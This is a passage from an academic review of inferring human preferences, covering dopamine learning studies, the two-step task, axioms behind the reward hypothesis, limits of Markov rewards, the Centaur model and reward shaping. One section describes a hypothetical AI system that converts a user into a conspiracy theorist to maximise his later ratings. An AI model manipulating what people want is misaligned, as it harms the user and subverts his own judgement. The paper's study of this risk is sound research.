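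Dopamine sometimes also rises gradually as a reward approaches. In *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales* (2025), whether these ramps appeared depended on the time between trials, not on the wait between cue and reward. Prediction-error models can produce such ramps with a suitable discount factor, but it is unclear why the discount factor should depend on the time between trials.

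Qian and colleagues tried to separate the accounts by giving animals extra rewards, which weaken the link between a cue and its reward. Extra rewards that arrived without warning weakened the link more than those with their own cue, and they took this as evidence for forecasting. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* (2026) suggests that the animals may instead have treated the two cues as interchangeable, in which case the cued extra rewards would have protected the original link.

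If ANCCR turned out to be right, that would not refute the broader view, because an animal that looks back for causes is still learning from reward. But an observer would have less reason to use the update rule above to model how a person's values change.

### The two-step task

Model-free learning from prediction errors needs no world model, but people clearly do plan. In *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors*, Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011) designed a game to measure how much people rely on each. On each turn the player chooses between two symbols, A and B. Symbol A leads to a green screen 70% of the time and a blue screen 30%, and B does the reverse. On either screen the player chooses again between two options, each with its own chance of paying out money. These chances drift, so the player has to keep learning, but the 70/30 rule never changes.

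Suppose a player chooses A, lands on the blue screen and wins. If every value starts at 0.5 and the step size is 0.4, the win raises a value to $0.5 + 0.4 \times (1 - 0.5) = 0.7$. A model-free learner credits A, which now leads B by 0.7 to 0.5, and chooses A again. A model-based learner credits the blue screen and works out which choice is more likely to lead back there. A is now worth $0.7 \times 0.5 + 0.3 \times 0.7 = 0.56$ and B is worth $0.3 \times 0.5 + 0.7 \times 0.7 = 0.64$, so this player switches to B.

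| What happened last turn | Model-free learner | Model-based learner |
|---|---|---|
| Usual screen, win | Repeats the symbol | Repeats the symbol |
| Unusual screen, win | Repeats the symbol | Switches |
| Usual screen, no win | Switches | Switches |
| Unusual screen, no win | Switches | Repeats the symbol |

Seventeen people played about 200 turns each. They tended to repeat a symbol after a win, which is the sign of model-free learning. But the effect of a win also depended on whether the symbol had led to its usual screen, which indicates planning. Daw and colleagues then fitted a model that chooses by a weighted average of model-free and model-based values. For the median player, the weights were 61% model-free and 39% model-based.

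The players did this in a brain scanner. Activity in the ventral striatum, an area that neuroscientists associate with dopamine and prediction errors, reflected both model-free and model-based values, though the researchers had expected only model-free ones. It reflected model-based values more strongly in players whose choices were more model-based. The two sorts of learning may therefore be less separate in the brain than is usually described in textbooks.

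### When a wrong world model looks like a habit

Carolina Feher da Silva and Todd Hare came to doubt the 61% by accident. *Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?* describes how they set up a version of the game to study habits and found that participants behaved in ways neither kind of learning could explain. They concluded that people had misunderstood the rules, so they replaced the abstract symbols and probabilities with a story, about magic carpets in one version and spaceships in another. The signs of model-free learning disappeared when the story gave participants a reason for the unusual outcomes.

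A 2018 poster by Feher da Silva and Hare reported that the median weight on model-based values was 0.39 in Daw and colleagues' original experiment and 0.27 in a repeat with 206 people. Among the 45 people who heard a story, the median was 0.76 for one story and 0.79 for the other.

They also simulated players who planned every move but slightly misunderstood the game. One believed that choosing a particular symbol brought bad luck and halved the value of whatever followed. Another learned quickly from usual screens, with a step size of 0.8, and slowly from unusual ones, with a step size of 0.2, as people might if they took the unusual screens for flukes. Starting from values of 0.5, a win on the usual screen puts this player's last symbol ahead by 0.16, while a win on the unusual screen puts the other symbol ahead by 0.04, so on average wins make the player more likely to repeat its last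 choice. The standard analysis classed both kinds of player as partly model-free, although neither did any model-free learning.

A further test relied on different pictures in the spaceship game having the same meaning. A model-free learner attaches value to the picture, so a win with one picture should not affect its choices when another appears. Participants' wins did affect their next choices when the picture changed, by about as much as when it stayed the same. In *Humans are primarily model-based...* (2019), Feher da Silva and Hare argue that people come to the game with many different models of how it works, and that a single scale from model-free to model-based can't describe them.

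Their strongest result may not hold up. A preregistered repeat of the magic-carpet experiment with 59 people found a mixture of model-based and model-free learning, even after the researchers left out everyone who had failed a question about the rules. Good instructions probably make people plan more, but it's doubtful that they remove model-free learning altogether.

People plan much less when nobody explains the game to them. *Explicit knowledge of task structure is a primary determinant of human model-based action* (Castro-Rodrigues, Akam and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment in which people played a simpler version of the game without being told how it worked. In the first 300 turns, the choices of 67 healthy volunteers showed no clear sign of planning. By the third session of 300 turns, only 10 of them were using a world model to choose. Planning increased sharply once the researchers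 explained the rules. Models of three kinds of planner with mistaken beliefs about the game fitted the uninstructed choices worse than the standard models did. This is some evidence against the idea that people were planning from a misunderstanding of the game, but they could have misunderstood it in many other ways.

From the first session, the volunteers took about 399 milliseconds to press the next key after a usual outcome and 514 after an unusual one. They had learned which outcome to expect well enough to prepare for it, but most did not use that knowledge when making their choices. An observer trying to infer such a person's world model would therefore draw different conclusions from their choices than from their reaction times.

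### Habit and working memory

Collins (2025), in *A habit and working memory model...*, questions whether people learn from prediction errors even in simpler tasks. Her participants had to learn which of three keys went with each picture in a set of two to six. People can remember what worked when the set is small, but six pictures overload their memory, so any slower kind of learning they have should show.

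Collins examined which wrong keys people pressed. Each picture has two wrong keys, and under prediction-error learning every press of a wrong key lowers its value, so a person who makes another mistake should tend to choose the wrong key they have pressed less often. People did this with small sets. With six pictures, they no longer avoided their earlier mistakes in four of the five datasets that had sets of that size. In two datasets, most of their late mistakes with large sets repeated earlier ones.

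Her explanation combines a fast, forgetful working memory with a slow habit. The habit strengthens whatever the person just did, whether or not it was right:

$$H(s,a) \leftarrow H(s,a) + \alpha\,[\,1 - H(s,a)\,]$$

If a wrong key has a strength of 1/3 and the step size is 0.1, pressing it again would lower its strength to 0.30 under prediction-error learning, but the habit raises it to 0.40. A person with only this habit would perform at chance. Working memory leads people to press the right keys often enough for the habit to form around those keys, and the combination can look just like reinforcement learning.

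This model fitted better than versions with prediction-error learning in all seven datasets, which covered 594 people, including children and people with schizophrenia. Two other papers offer some support. In *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning* (2026), people choosing repeatedly among four options seemed to replace an option's old value with the latest reward, as working memory would, instead of adjusting it gradually. *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle* (2024) cites evidence that dopamine in one part of the striatum signals surprise about the action taken, not about the reward, and habits could be learned from that sort of signal.

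Collins doesn't claim to have ruled out reinforcement learning. A model with working memory, habit and prediction errors fits her data less well but can reproduce the pattern of mistakes, and other tasks might bring out a kind of learning that hers did not. Her results still give an observer reason to be careful, because a habit's strength reflects how often someone has done something, and an observer who treats it as a measure of liking will count past mistakes as things the person wanted.

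### Byrnes's model-based picture of the brain

Laboratory games isolate small pieces of learning. Steven Byrnes (2021), in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, proposes how the pieces might fit together in a whole person, partly because he thinks engineers may one day build AI on similar lines. His picture has three main parts:

- A world model, which the neocortex learns from scratch during a person's life. It predicts, for example, that a dropped ball will bounce.
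- A value function, also learned, which says how good or bad a plan, a situation or a thought would be. It is why someone moves a chair to avoid stubbing a toe.
- An innate reward signal, which comes largely from the hypothalamus and brainstem and trains the value function.

The person plans with the world model and picks whatever the value function rates highest. They cannot look up the reward for something they haven't done. For example, someone may expect a film to bore them the second time, watch it anyway and find that they like it even more.

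Byrnes compares the reward signal to a small demon that edits an agent's desires. When something turns out better than the agent expected, the signal raises the value of whatever the agent was thinking about at the time. This process follows simple rules and involves no understanding of the world, so the desires it produces can conflict. A person can want both to get an early start and to stay in bed, and the same plan can seem attractive or not depending on how they think about it.

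People therefore mostly don't aim at reward itself. A child learns that candy predicts reward and comes to want candy. Years later the child learns that certain signals in the brain predict the same reward, but doesn't come to want those signals. This is another case of the blocking effect, since candy already accounts for the reward and leaves no prediction error to learn from. Byrnes thinks nearly everyone wants to feel good to some extent, but hardly anyone wants only that.

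The reward signal in his account also doesn't fit neatly into the $r(s,a)$ of a Markov decision process. When someone thinks of eating a salty cracker, a learned part of the brain predicts that the plan will bring salt, and the brainstem rewards the thought if the body is short of salt. The reward therefore depends on the condition of the body, which an observer could in principle include in $s$. But it also depends on the person's own predictions, whereas reward is usually treated as coming from outside the person.

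No experiment tests this picture as a whole, and Byrnes says parts of it still confuse him. Its value function also depends on the kind of learning that Collins did not find in her task. The picture is most useful as a reminder that what trains a person may differ from what moves them to act.

### Which part is the preference?

An observer who accepts something like this picture still has to decide which part of it to call what the person wants. One answer is the reward signal. In this sense, a viewer who has not yet discovered thrillers may already have a taste for them, because they would enjoy them, and a good recommendation system should find this out. An observer who adopts this answer treats early choices as mistakes and has a fairly stable target.

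The view that people simply want reward in the brain has the awkward consequence that an electrode supplying it might satisfy them completely, though most people would refuse one. Schultz and colleagues describe rats that press a bar to stimulate their own brains through an electrode, often in preference to food or sex. They also note that cocaine and amphetamine are addictive partly because they prolong the effects of dopamine.

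The natural alternative is the learned value function, which Byrnes calls "desires". He wouldn't mind if his taste in ice cream drifted from chocolate to strawberry, but he would mind very much if his hypothalamus and brainstem gradually made him stop loving his children. An observer who looked only at the reward signal couldn't make sense of this objection, since the signal would be causing the change.

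But learned values include errors. Someone who has refused olives since eating a bad one as a child might love them if they tried another. Learned values also include cravings, such as those of a smoker who wishes to quit. An observer could count only the desires that a person would endorse on reflection, but would then need to ask the person about them, since a craving and an endorsed desire can lead to the same choice.

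Whether an observer should infer a person's learned values or their reward signal depends on what the observer is trying to do. To predict what someone will order tonight, the observer needs their learned values and habits. To predict what they will order after a year in a new country, it helps to know what they will find rewarding when they try it. Someone who wants to help probably needs to know both, and also which changes in their own tastes the person would welcome. Ordinary IRL captures only the learned values, because it fits a reward function to choices that come from what the person has learned so far, while the reward signal shows up only in how those choices change.

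### Inferring what a learner wants

In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Karim Abdel Sadek, Mark Bedaywi, Rhys Gould and Stuart Russell treat the reward as the preference and ask what an observer can infer while the person is still discovering it. On each turn the person takes an action and finds out its reward, but the observer sees only the action. The observer must also assume something about how well the person learns, and the researchers compare two such assumptions.

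The first is that the person is a no-regret learner. Regret is the reward that the person loses by not having taken the best action from the start. In the simplest case, there is one state and each action has a fixed reward $r(a)$. If $r^*$ is the reward of the best action, the regret after $T$ turns must satisfy

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[\,r^* - r(a_t)\,\big] \le f(T), \qquad \frac{f(T)}{T} \to 0$$

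In other words, the person may make any number of mistakes, so long as the average loss per turn shrinks towards zero.

An observer can learn the best action from such a person with almost no effort, by guessing that the person's last action has a reward of 1 and every other action 0. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, someone who acted on these guesses would lose at most $1 + f(T)$ in total, because they would make the same mistakes as the person one turn later, plus at most one bad guess at the beginning.

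Someone in a new job tries three places for lunch, worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, and then stays with the third. Their regret is $0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1$. A colleague with the same tastes who starts at the worst place and then copies them a day behind has a regret of $0.7 + 1.1 = 1.8$. With many states, an observer copies the person's last action in each state, and the observer's regret exceeds the person's by at most one per state.

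The best action is also all that an observer can count on learning from a no-regret learner. For example, one person might love one of three lunch places and dislike the others, while another person likes all three equally. If both go to that same place every day from the first day, neither has any regret. Because they behave identically, any guess about the size of their rewards must be wrong by a fixed amount for at least one of them, however long the observer watches. This is a serious limit. The observer can imitate a person by copying their last action, but if the lunch place closes, the observer has no idea where the person would go next or whether they would care.

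The second assumption is that the person makes softmax choices based on a current estimate of the rewards, $\hat r_t$, and that the estimate improves:

$$\pi_t(a) \propto e^{\hat r_t(a)/\sigma}, \qquad \sum_{t=1}^{T}\max_a\big|\hat r_t(a) - r(a)\big| \le f(T)$$

Here $f(T)$ must grow no faster than $T^c$ for some $c < 1$. This person keeps taking worse actions occasionally, so the observer can infer from these lapses how much they like each option.

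To use this, the observer calculates the share of turns $p_t(a)$ on which the person has chosen each action so far, then inverts the softmax formula:

$$r_t(a) = \sigma\Big[\log p_t(a) - \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a'}\log p_t(a')\Big]$$

where $|A|$ is the number of actions. The second term fixes the average reward at zero, because adding the same amount to every reward would not change the person's choices. The observer also has to know the noise scale $\sigma$.

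Suppose a commuter took the highway on half of mornings in the spring and on 96% of them in the autumn. If he had finished learning by the autumn and his noise scale is 5 minutes, he finds the highway better by $5 \times \log(96/4)$, or about 16 minutes. An observer who averages over both seasons sees 73% and infers about 5 minutes. After nine periods like the autumn, the average is 91% and the estimate is about 12 minutes. After 99, the estimate is about 15 minutes. The estimate approaches the correct value slowly because the average still includes the months when the commuter didn't know what he liked. An observer who could tell when he had stopped learning would get a better estimate by leaving out the spring data.

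This provably works in general. If the person's total error grows like $\sqrt T$, the observer's total error grows only slightly faster, so the average error per turn shrinks to zero. A similar result holds with many states, if errors count for less in states the person rarely visits. Both results leave out the period before the person has tried every action. They are also weak when some action is very rare, because the observer then has few lapses to learn from.

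Abdel Sadek and colleagues conjecture that some method can do better. They measure the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the softmax policy implied by the observer's guess and the one implied by the true reward. With one state, they think the total divergence over $T$ turns can be kept to the order of $\sqrt{|A|\,T}/\sigma$, and they expect a similar bound with many states. Such a bound would cover the early turns and would not get worse when an action is rare. They prove neither conjecture and leave open what happens when the same action brings different rewards at different times.

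All of these guarantees also assume that the person eventually learns what is good for them, which seems doubtful for the volunteers who played 900 turns without working out the rules. The person who gave up olives after one bad one is neither kind of learner. If they would have loved olives, they miss out a little at every party for the rest of their life, so their average regret never shrinks. Because they never eat another olive, their estimate never improves, and an observer who copies them will avoid olives too.

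## The view that people have no single reward function to recover

Suppose a woman can stay in a democracy where she risks poverty, or emigrate to a country where she would be comfortable but have no political freedom. She may be unable to say which life is better. An observer who models her with a reward function still has to assume that she either prefers one life or values them equally, because the function gives each life a number.

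On this view, there may be no single reward function to infer. People value several things that don't share a scale, they often form a preference only when they have to choose, and their preferences change. There may then be no answer to whether someone's real preferences are their learned desires or the reward signal in their brain. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) would still return a reward function for the woman, because it picks whichever candidate best fits her behaviour.

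### The reward hypothesis and its five axioms

The reward hypothesis, due to Richard Sutton, holds that all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected sum of a single reward. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly which preferences fit it. They start from histories, which are finite records of what someone observes and does. When the outcome is uncertain, the person compares lotteries, which give each history a probability. The person's preferences between lotteries must satisfy five axioms:

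1. Completeness: given any two lotteries, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them.
2. Transitivity: someone who likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C.
3. Independence: someone who prefers A to B also prefers a coin flip between A and C to the same flip between B and C, whatever C is and however biased the coin.
4. Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the person's ranking, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
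5. Temporal γ-indifference: adding the same first step $t$ to two lotteries multiplies the strength of the preference between them by $\gamma(t)$, a number from 0 to 1 that depends only on that step.

The first four come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who proved that anyone who satisfies them ranks lotteries by the expected value of some utility function $u$. The fifth lets an observer split that utility into steps:

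$$u(t\cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

Here $t\cdot h$ is the history that begins with step $t$ and continues with $h$, and $\gamma(t)$ is a discount factor that can vary from step to step. Bowling and colleagues prove that a reward of this kind exists if and only if the preferences satisfy all five axioms.

People violate at least three of these axioms, including independence. Many would rather have a million dollars for certain than a lottery with an 89% chance of one million, a 10% chance of five million and a 1% chance of nothing. Yet many of the same people prefer a 10% chance of five million to an 11% chance of one million. The only difference between the two decisions is that the other 89% of cases pay a million in the first and nothing in the second, which should not affect the choice if independence holds. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024)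 cites this pattern, the Allais paradox, as a reason to think that rewards do not capture some attitudes to risk.

Hyperbolic discounting violates the fifth axiom, because adding the same wait to two payments can reverse a person's preference between them. Multiplying a preference by $\gamma(t)$ can weaken it or reduce it to indifference, but never reverse it. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites experiments in which people's preferences were incomplete, as the emigrant's seem to be.

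### Yesterday's route

Some ordinary wishes also fail the fifth axiom. Suppose a commuter wants variety, and his rule is "do not take the route I took yesterday". He starts every morning at home, and the observer's state records only his location. The highway has a reward of $x$ and the side street a reward of $y$. If $x$ and $y$ differ, alternating earns less than taking the better road every day, because it earns a weighted average of the two. If they are equal, every sequence of roads is equally good, including the highway every day.

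The problem disappears once the state includes yesterday's route. The observer can then assign a reward of 1 for taking a different road from yesterday and 0 for taking the same one, which makes alternating the best policy.

An observer who ignores which road the commuter took the day before will see him on the highway half the time and, assuming softmax choice, conclude that he likes the two roads equally. The observer will then give the two roads even odds each day, even though the previous day's road determines his choice. They would also expect him to have little reason to mind if the city closed the side street, but he would lose the variety he cares about.

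Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, prove that such cases exist for several kinds of task. They call a reward Markov if it depends only on the current state and action, and perhaps the next state. One of their examples has two states and two actions, and the agent must choose each action in exactly one state. A commuter faces this problem if he wants to come home by a different road from the one he took in the morning but doesn't care which comes first. With $m$ for morning rewards and $e$ for evening ones, his four possible days are worth

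$$\text{acceptable: } m_H + e_S,\;\; m_S + e_H \qquad\quad \text{unacceptable: } m_H + e_H,\;\; m_S + e_S$$

where $H$ is the highway and $S$ the side street. Both pairs add up to the same total, so the two acceptable days can't both be better than the two unacceptable ones.

Abel and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm that either finds a reward for a task or establishes that none exists. They ran it on random tasks in small random environments, where each task was a set of acceptable policies. In nearly every setting some tasks had no reward, and the share was higher when the acceptable policies differed more from one another. Random tasks are not a sample of what people want, so this doesn't show how often the problem arises with people. More important for IRL, they also prove that some tasks have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in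 both. An observer could therefore infer a reward that works on today's roads but fails when the roads change.

Adding information to the state repairs many of these failures, but larger state spaces take more data to learn. Remembering yesterday's choice between two roads doubles the number of states, remembering a week of choices multiplies it by 128, and remembering thirty days multiplies it by more than a billion. Some wishes can be modelled by adding much less. For someone who wants to keep a promise, the observer may only have to add whether the promise is still outstanding, but has to know that the promise was made.

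### Several goals, risk and keeping options open

A mother wants at least 20 hours a week with her children and, once she has that, as much pay as possible. She ranks three jobs as follows:

| Job | Hours with her children | Weekly pay | Her ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 1,000 dollars | Best |
| B | 30 | 900 dollars | Second |
| C | 10 | 1,500 dollars | Worst |

An observer can't reproduce her preferences by valuing each hour with her children at a fixed dollar rate and adding that to her pay. She prefers A to B, so an hour would have to be worth less than 10 dollars to her, but she also prefers A to C, so it would have to be worth more than 50.

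In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) prove that if someone has several goals, each with its own reward function, a single reward function can reproduce their ranking of all policies only if that ranking comes from a weighted sum of the separate rewards. A single reward function therefore can't represent the mother's threshold. Except in degenerate cases, it also can't represent putting safety before everything else or judging a life by whichever goal is going worst.

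Attitudes to risk cause a similar problem. Most people would take 900,000 dollars for certain over a 50% chance of two million. Economists explain this with a utility that rises more and more slowly with wealth, such as its square root, which gives the certain sum a utility of about 949 and the gamble an expected utility of about 707. Skalse and Abate prove that, for discount factors of 0.5 or more, no adjustment to the reward at each step can make the total come out as a square root. If two reward functions rank every conceivable history in the same order, one total is a rescaled version of the other plus a constant, which a square root is not. The adjustment fails because the value of the next thousand dollars depends on how much the person already has, and a reward on the current state can't reflect this unless the state includes the running total.

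People also care about what they could do. A guest at a party may relax because the last train hasn't left, even though she plans to stay the night. An observer who knows the environment can list the situations from which she could still get home and attach a reward to each, but the list will be wrong if the timetable changes. Skalse and Abate prove that an ordinary reward can express any goal of this sort in one particular environment, but that no single reward can express it in every environment unless the goal doesn't really depend on what is possible. This is a problem for counterfactual prediction, because the inferred reward is specific to the old timetable.

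All of these results concern how someone ranks every policy, including the bad ones. Skalse and Abate show that there is always a suitable reward if the observer only needs it to make one definite policy the best in one environment. But an observer who wants to know what people will do when their first choice is unavailable needs the rest of the ranking.

### Values without a common scale

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue on philosophical grounds that many human preferences are incomplete because people's values can't always be measured against one another. The emigrant may have a preferential gap, in which she neither prefers one country nor finds them equally good. A small bonus helps to distinguish a gap from a tie. If the two lives were exactly tied, an extra 100 dollars a year abroad would make her leave, so if she is still as undecided with the bonus, they were not tied.

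Softmax choice treats the two cases alike. If half of the people in her position emigrate, an observer using this model infers that the options have equal value and predicts that a bonus for emigrating worth one noise scale will raise the share to 73%. For people with a gap, the same bonus might change nothing.

A traditional objection is that incomplete preferences are irrational because they leave a person open to exploitation. Someone with no preference between A and B might trade A for B, then trade B for a slightly worse version of A. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, drawing on work by Thornley and Petersen, reply that such a person can avoid this by never accepting anything worse than an option they have already turned down. That seems right, but the person's choices then depend on earlier offers as well as present ones, so the observer again needs a record of the past.

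Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that preferences are not basic. In their account, people evaluate options by separate standards, weigh those standards against one another where they can, and then decide. Someone choosing a film might judge how funny and how artistic each one is, and weigh these differently when the children are watching. A reward function fitted to their choices on family evenings would mix what they value with the weights they used on those evenings, so it would predict their choices on other evenings badly. This is a proposal for how to model people that the paper does not test experimentally, but it explains why a person with stable values can seem to have unstable preferences.

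Social roles also make it harder to infer what people want from what they do. A teacher who marks her own daughter's exam as strictly as everyone else's is following a norm of her job. An observer who inferred her wants from her marking would conclude that she cares no more about her daughter than about the other pupils. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think an AI assistant should likewise follow standards that suit its role and that the people it affects have agreed on, instead of trying to satisfy its user's preferences.

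### Preferences that change

A viewer who discovers a love of thrillers may have had the taste all along. In other cases the person's taste changes, and the observer may be the cause. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) model this by giving the person a different reward function $R_\theta$ for each state of mind $\theta$. An AI system's actions can change both the situation and $\theta$.

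In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He hates the idea at first, so he rates the first exposure −100. That exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he rates each later one 100. A system that maximises the sum of the ratings Bob gives at the time will therefore convert him whenever it plans more than two steps ahead. Recommendation systems that maximise clicks over time have roughly this objective.

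Using a person's initial reward function would protect Bob but harm Derek, in an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. A system that serves his initial ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, even though he gets a reward of −10 per step under his new reward function. Using the person's final reward function is worse, because it leaves the system free to change what the person wants through persuasion.

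Carroll and colleagues compare eight such objectives and find that each either encourages the AI to influence the person in ways they may not want or is too cautious to be useful. The most principled one allows only policies that every version of the person would prefer to having no help at all, so in Bob's case the AI would do nothing.

Bob's state of mind could become part of the state, as yesterday's route did. The result is an ordinary Markov decision process (MDP), and it may predict his clicks very well. But its reward is the rating Bob gives at each moment, so maximising it still means converting him. The larger state specifies how Bob will judge things later, but not whether that judgement should count.

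Carroll and colleagues point out that the mathematics can't settle this, because the same numbers can describe situations that call for opposite answers. If the system had instead offered Bob piano lessons, which he dreaded at first and later loved, most people would approve of the influence, even though the model would be the same. These toy examples show that a complete record of Bob's preferences over time would still leave open how to help him, but they don't show how often real systems change what people want.

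### Predicting people without a reward

If people have no single reward function, an observer could just predict what they do instead. The most ambitious attempt at this is Centaur, a model presented in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) built it from the language model Llama 3.1 70B. They wrote out 160 psychology experiments as text, including every choice each participant made. This dataset, Psych-101, covers about 60,000 people and 10.7 million choices. They then trained a small set of added parameters, equal to 0.15% of the original model, to predict each choice from the text before it.

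The table converts the published scores into the typical probability that each model gave to what people actually chose.

| Test | Centaur | Llama without the extra training | Cognitive models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| The two-step task, retold with magic carpets | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| A gambling task with three options instead of two | 66% | 54% | 38% |

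The cognitive models came from earlier psychology and included several kinds of reinforcement learning. Centaur beat them in all but one of the familiar experiments. The comparison somewhat favours Centaur, because each cognitive model used one set of parameters for everybody, while Centaur could adapt to each participant based on their earlier choices.

Binz and colleagues also had Centaur play on its own, with its own choices fed back in. This is a harder test because early mistakes can affect everything that follows. In a two-option gambling task, Centaur scored 54.1 on average, against 52.8 for people, and in the two-step task it reproduced the human mixture of model-based and model-free play. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) uses the same kind of test and gives a less favourable assessment of Centaur as a stand-in for a participant.

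Some of Centaur's success may have little to do with understanding the tasks. *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025) tests it on altered versions of the four tasks it predicted best. Centaur still beat the cognitive models on all four when the instructions were deleted or told it to answer "J" every time. When given only the list of past choices, with no description of the task, it still beat them on two. Centaur did best with the original text, so it does use the instructions. But it evidently also relies on patterns in the choices, such as a tendency to repeat the last one, and these could disappear when the rules change.

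Other critics question whether Centaur is a model of the mind at all. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects that it proposes no mechanism, and *Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models* (2026) compares it to a reader who guesses how a story about an experiment will end. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) argues that a model can match people's answers without reaching them the same way. There is some evidence that Centaur does reach them differently. According to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*, Bowers and his colleagues found that its short-term memory and reaction times were quite unlike a person's. Critics quoted by *Science* (2025) said that it recalled too many digits and responded at superhuman speed. Its predictions may therefore be unreliable where people's choices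 depend on the limits of their memory.

Centaur can still help researchers who want an explanation. Binz and colleagues studied how people choose between two products that four experts have rated. They started from a simple rule (count the positive ratings and let the best expert break ties) and looked at the choices that Centaur predicted better than the rule did. Those choices led them to blend the two parts of the rule, and the blended version fitted as well as Centaur. It also gives each product a score and applies softmax choice, so they were back to a model with a value for each option. In *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026), AI agents developed theories from experiments on participants simulated by Centaur, and some of the theories carried over to experiments with real people.

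Centaur's results with the magic carpets and the third option give some hope that such a model can predict behaviour in a changed environment, because it had seen neither in training. In both tests, however, it was given each participant's earlier choices in the new game. An economist who wants to know what drivers will do under a new tax needs a prediction before anyone has paid it. Centaur's training data also come from laboratory tasks with mostly Western and educated participants, so its results are weak evidence about how people make decisions about taxes or careers.

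A model that predicts a person's choices reveals little about what is good for that person. If a smoker wants to quit, a perfect model of him would still predict another cigarette. The prediction would be correct, but it wouldn't show that smoking the cigarette was a mistake. An observer could use the model to predict what the smoker would choose if he were calm and well informed, and treat that choice as what he really wants. That might be sensible, but the observer would be the one deciding to trust the calm choice over the one made while craving.

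### How far a richer reward can go

Defenders of rewards can reply that the failures above come from using too simple a reward. Bowling and colleagues show that the first four axioms are enough if the reward may depend on the whole history $h$. The reward for a new step $t$ is then the utility it adds:

$$r(t;h) = u(h\cdot t) - u(h)$$

This covers the examples of yesterday's route and the square root of wealth, but not the emigrant or the Allais paradox, which violate the first four axioms. It can also require a perfect memory of everything that has happened. And a reward this flexible can fit any behaviour without explaining it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that if a shopper buys ten apples and then two oranges, one utility function that fits gives a value of 1 to exactly that sequence of purchases. That function does not predict what the shopper will buy next week.

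Bowling and colleagues also respond to violations of the axioms by distinguishing people's goals from how they behave in pursuing them. A person might choose inconsistently between lotteries and still have consistent goals. This is a fair answer to the Allais paradox if people would correct their choices once someone explained the inconsistency. It is much less convincing for the emigrant, who may think as carefully as possible and still find that her values don't settle the matter.

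The best defence of the single-reward view is the more modest claim that, within one kind of task, people often trade their values off against one another, and a single reward can describe the result well enough. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept this for tasks like buying groceries and planning a trip, where the trade-offs between cost and quality or time and comfort are familiar. The taxi and Google Maps studies both involve tasks of this kind, which may partly explain why their rewards worked as well as they did.

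A reward may mislead when it is used outside the range where it was fitted. If every job the mother has considered left her at least 20 hours with her children, she always took the best-paid one, so a reward for pay alone fits her record perfectly. When she is offered job C, which pays 1,500 dollars a week but leaves her only 10 hours with her children, that reward predicts that she will take it.

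## Can behaviour separate what people want from what they believe and how they plan?

If a commuter takes the highway on 73% of mornings, an observer can't tell whether he likes the highway or expects few jams. The observer could tell by learning what the commuter expects, as long as the commuter plans in the way the observer assumes. But when choices have later consequences, even an observer who knows exactly what a person believes and how they plan can't infer a unique reward function from the person's choices.

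### Reward shaping

The driver with a nearly empty tank can lose 5 minutes by stopping for fuel, or drive past and take a 1/4 chance of a breakdown tomorrow that would lose 40 minutes. Another driver doesn't mind breakdowns, but dislikes passing a fuel station with a low tank as much as losing 9 minutes. With a discount factor of 0.9, stopping is worth −5 to both drivers, and driving past today and stopping tomorrow is worth about −12.4, so they make the same choices with the same probabilities.

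The 9 minutes is the expected cost of a breakdown, $0.9 \times \tfrac{1}{4} \times 40$, moved from the breakdown itself to the decision that risks it. Researchers call this kind of move reward shaping. In general, it turns a reward $r$ into

$$r_h(s,a) = r(s,a) + \beta\sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a)\,h(s') - h(s)$$

where $h$ can be any function that gives a number to each state. Here $h$ is −40 for a breakdown and 0 for every other state. Shaping changes the value of every action in a state by the same amount, $-h(s)$. Softmax choice depends only on the differences between actions, so the policy stays the same. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed in 1999 that shaping doesn't change which policies are best either.

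*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) proves that shaping is the only ambiguity left when the observer knows the dynamics, the discount factor and the noise scale, and the person plans by softmax over soft values. For any values the observer assigns to the states, exactly one reward function produces both those values and the observed policy, so the observer is missing one number per state.

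The two drivers behave differently once the environment changes. If their cars get reserve tanks that prevent breakdowns, the driver who minded breakdowns will drive past the station. The other will still stop, because stopping loses 5 minutes and driving past loses 9.

An observer could avoid this error by attaching the penalty to the outcome instead of the action. A penalty of 36 minutes for driving past and then breaking down also averages 9 minutes, and it no longer applies once breakdowns stop. But the observer can't tell which version is right from the choices drivers made before they had reserve tanks. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, allow rewards to depend on the next state in this way and find structure that Cao and colleagues' analysis does not capture.

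### A reward that fits any behaviour

If the observer sets $h$ equal to the person's own soft values, the shaped reward becomes

$$r(s,a) + \beta\sum_{s'}p(s'|s,a)V(s') - V(s) = Q(s,a) - V(s) = \sigma\log\pi(a|s)$$

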